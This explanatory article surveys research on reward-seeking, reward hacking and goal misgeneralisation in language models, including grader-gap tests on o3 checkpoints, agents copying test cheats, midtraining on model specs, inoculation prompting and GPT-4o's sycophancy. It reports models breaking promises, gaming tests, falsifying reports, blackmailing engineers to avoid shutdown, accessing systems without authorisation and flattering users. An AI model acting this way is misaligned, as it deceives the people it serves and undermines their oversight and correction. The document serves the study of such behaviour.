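*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed despite having better information. The agent moved around a simulated 3D world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each attempt. A correct visit earned a reward and a wrong one a penalty. In training, the agent learned to closely follow a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order.

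The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although standing still would have scored about zero. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had no sign during a level that anything was wrong, this agent received its past rewards as input, so it could in principle have detected the penalties and started exploring. But following the partner had almost always worked in training, so training did little to teach the agent to use that information.

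### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A language model can misgeneralise by trying to satisfy the grader rather than trying to do what its developers want. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In a video game, an experimenter can tell two such goals apart by moving the rewarded object to another part of the screen. A grader's approval can't be moved this way, so a language model's goal is harder to test.

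*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. The joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measures this by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

The researchers taught models what the grader prefers through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on generated texts that present chosen facts as true. They chose this over the simpler method of describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model may suspect a test. When they tried the simpler method, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a trap and sided with the user.

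In one version, the facts concern programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The researchers train two copies of the same model. The first copy trains on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which OpenAI's grader gives higher marks for comprehensions, while users prefer loops. The second trains on similar documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what users prefer. If they also described how AI models respond, the copies might imitate that description.

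Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers record how often each uses comprehensions. Write G for the grader, D for the opposing authority (here the users), f for comprehensions and ¬f for loops. The *grader gap* is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of programs with comprehensions that each copy writes. Suppose the first copy uses them in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would give 30 − 70 = −40, and one that ignored both would give zero. If the documents also brought comprehensions to mind more often, so that the rates rose to 80 and 40 percent, the gap would still be 40.

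The documents include an opposing authority because a model may use what it has learned about one party to guess what another wants. If it learned only that the grader likes comprehensions, it might infer that users like them too, and write them for that reason. This happened in early tests by Højmark and colleagues, who trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. It can't make this inference when the documents state that the two authorities disagree.

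A rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, so for most comparisons the researchers replaced each rate R with its log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)]. A rise from 50 to 90 percent is 40 points and multiplies the odds by 9, which adds 2.2 to the log-odds. A rise from 90 to 99 percent is only 9 points but multiplies the odds by 11, which adds 2.4.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run for capability with no safety training. They used three choices of programming style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law as a control. Four authorities make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies.

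The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. When neither authority was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

The average may overstate the increase for ordinary coding work. Ten of the 14 sets placed the coding in an ethically awkward situation, such as deciding whether to disable a monitor. The researchers chose them because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. On exercises from an existing programming benchmark, which are closer to ordinary work, the increase was smaller, and for some pairs it was uncertain.

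They then replaced style with honesty. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and the leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a programming job that required it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
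|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, so the change of scale doesn't explain the difference. In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken promise as a failure. It then wrote in its reasoning that the grader would run unit tests and mark an honest refusal as a fail. It made the promise, then used the tool anyway.

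The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so teaching it that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. But teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep most of its promises, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the job done. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

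The late checkpoint mostly left the job undone when it believed honesty would score well. This is close to Turner's description of an agent that prefers reward to a finished task. But Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that satisfies graders as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and the measurement can't distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

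### Checking the measurement

Nobody has independent evidence of what o3 was aiming for, so the researchers also tested models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version consistently favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users, but not far enough.

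Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On short tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Yudelson and Ivanov had found almost no wider misbehaviour when they trained the same two open models to cheat. The findings are compatible because a model can choose its programming style to suit a grader without being malicious.

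The results for o3 come from one run of one family of models, using checkpoints that had not yet had safety training, so they don't measure the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also tested fine-tuned copies, and did not broadly check whether the fine-tuning changed them in other ways. They considered other explanations for the rise, such as later checkpoints learning more from the documents, and judged none sufficient.

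A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The method worked reliably only after a lot of adjustment, and the copies didn't always recall the documents during a task. A copy that didn't recall them would show no gap even if it cared a great deal about graders. More capable models might also notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

### Knowing the purpose and not acting on it

The CoinRun agent and the late o3 checkpoint both departed from what their developers wanted, but probably for different reasons. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined a CoinRun agent's internal state, which seemed not to represent the coin at all. An agent like that doesn't know what its developers wanted. The o3 checkpoint could describe what the leadership wanted, but did something else.

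*Why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or confused, and the two cases need very different fixes. Explaining the purpose could help a confused model, but a model that already knows the purpose needs some other change, perhaps in what its training rewards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in 2025 that o3 could say its cheating was not what the user wanted. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found that frontier models cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on a general set of tasks and in more than 30 percent on research-engineering tasks, and that the models showed awareness that users didn't intend this. More capable models still cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in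 any other public model it had tested with the same software.

An answer given afterwards is limited evidence, though, because a model can recognise cheating in a record of its own work without having thought about it at the time. Newer tests use what models write while they work.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. It examined 681 runs in which an agent had cheated, using another model to classify what the agent wrote. In 404 runs (59 percent), the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. In 291 of those 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, which shows that the agent knew what it was doing but not that it knew anyone would object. The other 113 runs, about 17 percent of all 681, are better evidence that an agent doubted its method and submitted the work anyway.

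*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers two reasons to think that cheating in games is deliberate. Some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and dismissed legitimate moves before they cheated. Models that cheated once almost always cheated again in the same attempt. The first observation is good evidence, in the cases quoted, that the models knew they were breaking the rules. The second is weaker evidence, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will also repeat itself, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran right on level after level.

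Which goal a learner acquires also seems to vary between models. *Model Incrimination*, a paper investigating the motives behind suspicious behaviour, concludes that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it generally preferred less effort. It found no evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but problems with the tests limited confidence in this finding.

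A model can also have the ability to cheat without using it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures separately whether a model can predict what a flawed grader will accept and whether it exploits the flaw. In the environment it studied, only models that could make this prediction visibly cheated, and safety behaviour partly suppressed the cheating in those models. The ability to predict the grader therefore seems necessary for this kind of cheating but not sufficient.

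OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which a model gives its answer and then a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. If the model admits to having hacked a test, the admission raises its reward. A confession can reveal cheating that developers would have missed, but it doesn't remove any reward the main answer earned by cheating.

### A colleague's accepted shortcut

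A model can stop following a clearly stated rule when it learns what the grader accepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong. Vaid instructed every agent not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7 percent of the time when working alone.

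Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Among agents whose record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Those records came from live teams, so some of the difference could reflect problems that tempted every agent to cheat. In later experiments, where Vaid controlled the records, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.

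Luna's 44 percent cheating rate without any example is surprising for a model that rarely cheated alone. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed the sentence from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

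This looks like reward-seeking, but it has the ambiguity that Højmark and colleagues removed by adding an opposing authority. An agent may read "accepted" as a fact about the grader, or as a sign that the people in charge tolerate the shortcut. The agents' written reasoning often cited the acceptance as permission. Agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which may be why most of them copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

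A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for Luna. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of Luna agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 percent did when it was labeled "accepted".

None of these agents received training during the experiments, so Vaid's results concern how a fixed model responds to its surroundings. The effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

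Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the results also depended heavily on which problem was used. In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled records, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

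## Experiments in which the learner is told the reasons

Vaid's agents received their rule against bypassing the tests only after training. Researchers have also included the reasons for training in the training data, to test whether a learner that has read them generalises differently from one that has seen only the right behaviour.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

AI companies write documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then usually fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant follows the document. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage called *midtraining* before this fine-tuning. After its ordinary training on text, the model trains on many generated documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it.

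In the simplest experiment, a model is trained on conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A developer might want the model to learn from these to favour affordable things, but the same preferences could also reflect a liking for American things, or opinions about cheese that extend to nothing else.

The researchers trained one copy of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper and more accessible items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

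The demonstrations can't explain this difference, because both copies saw the same ones. The documents alone might have taught the two values, so the researchers also tested copies that had read the documents and then received only general training in following instructions. These copies showed the values less strongly in new areas than copies that had also seen the cheese conversations. The most likely explanation is that the conversations strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to them, as Bayes' rule would suggest for data that fit two purposes equally well. It's also possible that the conversations made both values a little stronger in every copy.

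### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried the method on *agentic misalignment*, a set of test scenarios in which an AI agent can do harm to protect itself or its goals. The model handles a company's email and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can then act to prevent this, for instance by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. None of the training conversations resembled these scenarios, since each was a single exchange with a user and involved no tools.

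The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust an argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

The researchers compared their method with one based on *deliberative alignment*, an OpenAI approach that trains a model on written reasoning about its specification as well as on the answers. The table shows how often two open Qwen models misbehaved.

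| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5-32B, but for Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning removed most of the misbehaviour on their own, so adding the documents made less difference.

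The gap also depends on the number of demonstrations. The researchers varied this number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. But with 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage of midtraining may not last through the heavy reasoning training that large models receive. These comparisons used one training run each.

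The documents may also let developers avoid training directly on a model's written reasoning. A model given the documents and then trained on demonstrations without written reasoning did better than one trained only on demonstrations with it. This would be useful because developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and some worry that training on it directly makes it less informative.

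### Explaining the rules or adding more of them

Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation and judgement, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. One argument for explanations is that a model can use the reason for a rule to handle cases the rule doesn't cover. The argument for rules is that values are vague and a longer list of rules covers more cases.

Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications that shared the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, and another added the reasons and values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the one with reasons. They used the same number of training tokens for all three, in both stages.

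Both additions reduced misbehaviour in the agent scenarios. They differed more in how often they prevented what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Suppose one rule requires an agent to keep the company's data safe. An agent facing replacement might argue that the new system is less secure, so the rule obliges it to block the change. A subrule against blocking its own replacement would stop this argument, but the agent could then find another. If the specification also explains that people must be able to correct or replace an AI system whose judgement may be wrong, all such arguments become harder to make.

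Length and amount of training were the same for reasons and subrules, so they can't explain why reasons did better here. But the difference for Qwen3 is only two percentage points. The experiment gives some evidence that explanations work better than subrules overall, and stronger evidence that an explained rule is harder to twist.

### Good conduct with and without an explanation

Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to remove this behaviour. Across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

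The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior on the test still fell only to 15 percent.

The researchers then had the model write its responses under instructions that encouraged it to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty, and argue against unjust rules without breaking them. They removed these instructions before training. The model still refused the bait in every example, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations, where before it had often just carried on with its work. Training on the best version of these responses lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Almost three times as much data of the same kind, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1 percent. The researchers had switched off the model's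 private reasoning, so all the explanations were in text that a user would see.

Another set of examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network before a person has to approve them. Claude declines to pick a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid and belongs to the people who run it. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act at once only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

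The advice examples don't resemble the tests, so the improvement is less likely to be a habit specific to blackmail scenarios. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, on scenarios similar to the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

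### Were the reasons responsible, or the writing?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the model refused the bait in both sets of responses, so its choice can't have caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples can't be the cause either. The responses with explanations may simply have been better written, though.

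For the advice examples, they removed steps from the process that produced the data. The rate of misbehaviour was 2 percent when Claude didn't improve the users' questions, which was within the margin of error of the rate for the full process. It was 19 percent when they left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

The last step clearly matters, but it can change the advice, the reasons for it and the quality of the prose at once. None of these comparisons includes answers that Claude rewrote just as carefully without giving reasons. Li and colleagues' comparison of reasons with subrules isolates the effect of reasons better, but it varied the specification rather than the quality of the explanations in the demonstrations. Together, the two studies make it likely that reasons help, but they don't show how much of the drop from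 15 to 3 percent comes from the reasons.

Approaches other than explaining the reasons can also generalise. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when testers put the models under pressure.

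### Documents, stories and later rewards

Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues chose stories partly because a narrator can describe why a character acts as well as what it does. They aren't sure the explanations caused the improvement, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

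The model remembered the content less accurately and made up more when the researchers turned the same documents into conversations, with a user asking about Claude's values and the assistant answering. They suspect that a model treats ordinary documents as sources of facts, but may learn from a conversation only that the assistant tends to make such claims.

To see whether later training would undo the effect, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained each with rewards for harmless behaviour. The versions that had already been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage, but the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. The researchers say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

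### Reciting a purpose without following it

A model can learn to repeat its developers' reasons without acting on them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the companies that build the largest models, tested this in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Under a charter, the dispatcher favours qualified crews that have had the least work lately, regardless of price, whereas a dispatcher that aims for profit hires the cheapest crew.

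Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In later cases where these were different crews, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents, and took the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after training on the profit documents. This agrees with the cheese experiment.

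Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with examples in which the dispatcher went against the documents. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13 percent of the time. In the reverse case, the model that had read about profit took the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

This result is less extreme than it looks, because the other 98 percent of the demonstrations fit both motives, and every demonstration that distinguished between them supported the opposing one. A learner that weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule might also switch to the opposing motive. The result is still worrying for developers, because a few flawed tasks in a large training set could have the same effect as those 164 examples.

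When the researchers asked about the charter in conversation, the model that had switched to profit still recited the rules and endorsed them about as often as the model that followed them. Interviews alone would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

Something similar happened when Baines and colleagues trained another model with reinforcement learning, using rewards instead of demonstrations on voyages where the two choices agreed. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points for the model trained on demonstrations. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

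The experiments also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations. Reading about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's success with these rules from 19 to 53 percent, and that of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without worked examples.

One reply is that the charter is mostly procedure. Nobody could work out from a belief in fairness that a crew's record of deferrals should break a tie before its place in a registry does. These rules therefore test memory more than understanding, and are weak evidence of whether a model could apply an explained principle to a new case. The reply doesn't explain the result with the 164 examples, where a little contrary training replaced the intended motive that the documents had already given the model. Most of the results come from one training run per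 condition, in a simple setting.

Kutasov and colleagues argue that their method does more than teach models to recite the constitution. Their experimental models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that remembering the text caused the better behaviour, because models that had read more documents would tend to improve on all three anyway. They also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

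### When the documents made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a largely negative result. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, including their reasons for avoiding the alternative. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose the wrong action, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

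On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the copy that had read about good AI behavior and the copy that had read about bad AI behavior behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the copy that had read neither. When they worked as agents, the three did equally well on average. The agent tests included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

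The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may help by making the model more aware of alignment as a subject. That would explain why their content mattered so little in situations unlike the training material.

OpenAI's result contradicts Li and colleagues less than it seems to. Li and colleagues' documents also had far less effect without demonstrations of the behaviour, and OpenAI deliberately left demonstrations out to isolate the effect of its documents. OpenAI's documents also described how fictional AI systems behave, and didn't give a developer's reasons for a particular set of demonstrations. The two studies suggest that stated reasons mainly affect what a model learns from examples that fit them.

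### Can a model behave well because it recognises the test?

The blackmail scenario is well known, so a model that recognises it may behave better only in that scenario. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so they can't have learned about it from published accounts. The models may still have recognised that the situation was contrived. OpenAI raises the same problem for its own experiment, since training on documents about misbehaving AI could teach a model to recognise tests of its conduct without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

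Later incidents are a reason for caution about the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic had applied to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in tests, but in 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that perfect results on the blackmail tests were a poor guide to behaviour under a different kind of temptation. They don't show how the models behave for ordinary users, because the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

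Most of the favourable evidence also comes from Anthropic or researchers working with it. A company has reasons to want its methods to work, and outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a private model with private data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results. Baines and colleagues could describe their set-up more fully in their published work because they used open models, but they point out that the companies may have better methods than the public ones they copied.

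Independent tests of finished products only partly solve this. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for two Claude models and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The products differ in too many ways for these figures to show whether explaining the reasons to a model made any difference.

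### Telling the learner that a cheat is allowed

Developers can also leave the unwanted behaviour in the training data and change what the learner is told about it. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Two groups published papers on the method in October 2025 under the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when later tested without that instruction, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

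The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish the probability p. If a single adjustable score controls the choice through the usual logistic formula, training on a Spanish answer raises that score in proportion to

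1 − p

Without the instruction, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. With the instruction, p might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The model can already produce the answer by following the instruction, so it hardly needs to change how it behaves when the instruction is absent.

Kutasov and colleagues applied the same reasoning in reverse, putting an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of very good conduct. The instruction made the good conduct more surprising, and they report that training reduced misbehaviour more than without it.

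An instruction's effect depends on its meaning, not just on the presence of extra text. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which usually makes them misbehave more widely. An instruction that described the model as malicious prevented most of this wider misbehavior, and so did one that mentioned subtle errors in its code. A very similar instruction that mentioned writing code but no errors did not. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact.

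Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating in *Inoculation Prompting*. In four settings, models learned less of the unwanted behaviour when they were trained with instructions that asked for it, such as one to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally protected better against it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 depending on the setting. There were exceptions, including three instructions that produced a lot of flattery but worked poorly as inoculation.

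### Anthropic's production environments

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in programming environments from its own production training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in these environments. The model learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour spread to deception and sabotage. Golechha and colleagues later reproduced this finding only in part.

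The researchers then varied what the training prompt told the model about cheating. A strict ban made sabotage and lying more likely. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model kept cheating but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour.

The cheat earned the same reward in both cases, but the prompt differed, and for a language model the prompt is part of the situation s in the policy-gradient formula. Rewarding the cheat makes the model more likely to do something it knows its developers have forbidden if the prompt forbids cheating, but something it has permission to do if the prompt allows it. A model trained on many texts about people who break rules may draw very different conclusions about its own character in the two cases.

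Permission can help only if cheating would otherwise spread into wider misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov saw hardly any such spread, even with a prompt that condemned cheating. So a developer can't assume that banning cheating will do harm in every training run, or that permitting it will prevent much.

### What the permission leaves behind

A developer who permits cheating may get more of it during training, and a model that passes by cheating gets less practice at solving the problem. Inoculation doesn't repair the faulty reward, so a developer who wants working programs still has to fix the tests.

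The model has also learned to behave badly when its prompt contains certain words, so the unwanted behaviour can return after training if a prompt resembles the one used in training. This is called *conditional misalignment*. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured it in models whose training prompts contained an invented "quarantine" marker. With an ordinary prompt, the misalignment score was 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on less similar ones. Adding the marker raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.37. Prompts about a sandbox or a simulation also raised them, but by less. Even a prompt that negated the original instruction often brought the behaviour back, although this varied widely between training runs.

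Developers can't prevent this just by avoiding the exact wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by their text and by the internal state they produced in the model. The internal state better predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back, so a prompt that looks harmless to a person may still do it. The study covered two behaviours in models from one family and found only a correlation.

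The instruction may also fail to work. In some experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), models that had not yet been fine-tuned often failed to produce the harmful behaviour the instruction asked for, perhaps because they refused. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the original wording.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the number of prompts that bring the unwanted behaviour back. Only examples that contain the behaviour get the instruction permitting it. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or prompts that negate the instruction, so the model also sees good behaviour alongside text that resembles the instruction.

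Another approach omits the permission. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, published by Anthropic on October 19, 2026) addresses the problem that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways a monitor misses. Its method, GRAFT, adds a separate set of parameters to the model. When the monitor detects a cheat, the resulting update changes only those parameters, and the researchers remove them after training.

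Removing the removable parameters could also prevent cheats that the monitor had failed to detect, while the model still learned the intended task. This may be because, once these parameters produce the detected cheats, they also come to produce similar ones that the monitor misses. So far the researchers have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

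## Reward errors found in released models

Reward errors also occur outside experiments. OpenAI has described two that it made while training the models behind ChatGPT and understood only after releasing those models. One led ChatGPT to flatter its users, and the other led it to talk about goblins.

### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version was more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people even when this made its answers less honest or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", according to Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made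 ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response on criteria such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

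Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward was reasonable. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and users know what they wanted, whereas a paid labeller has to guess. But people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

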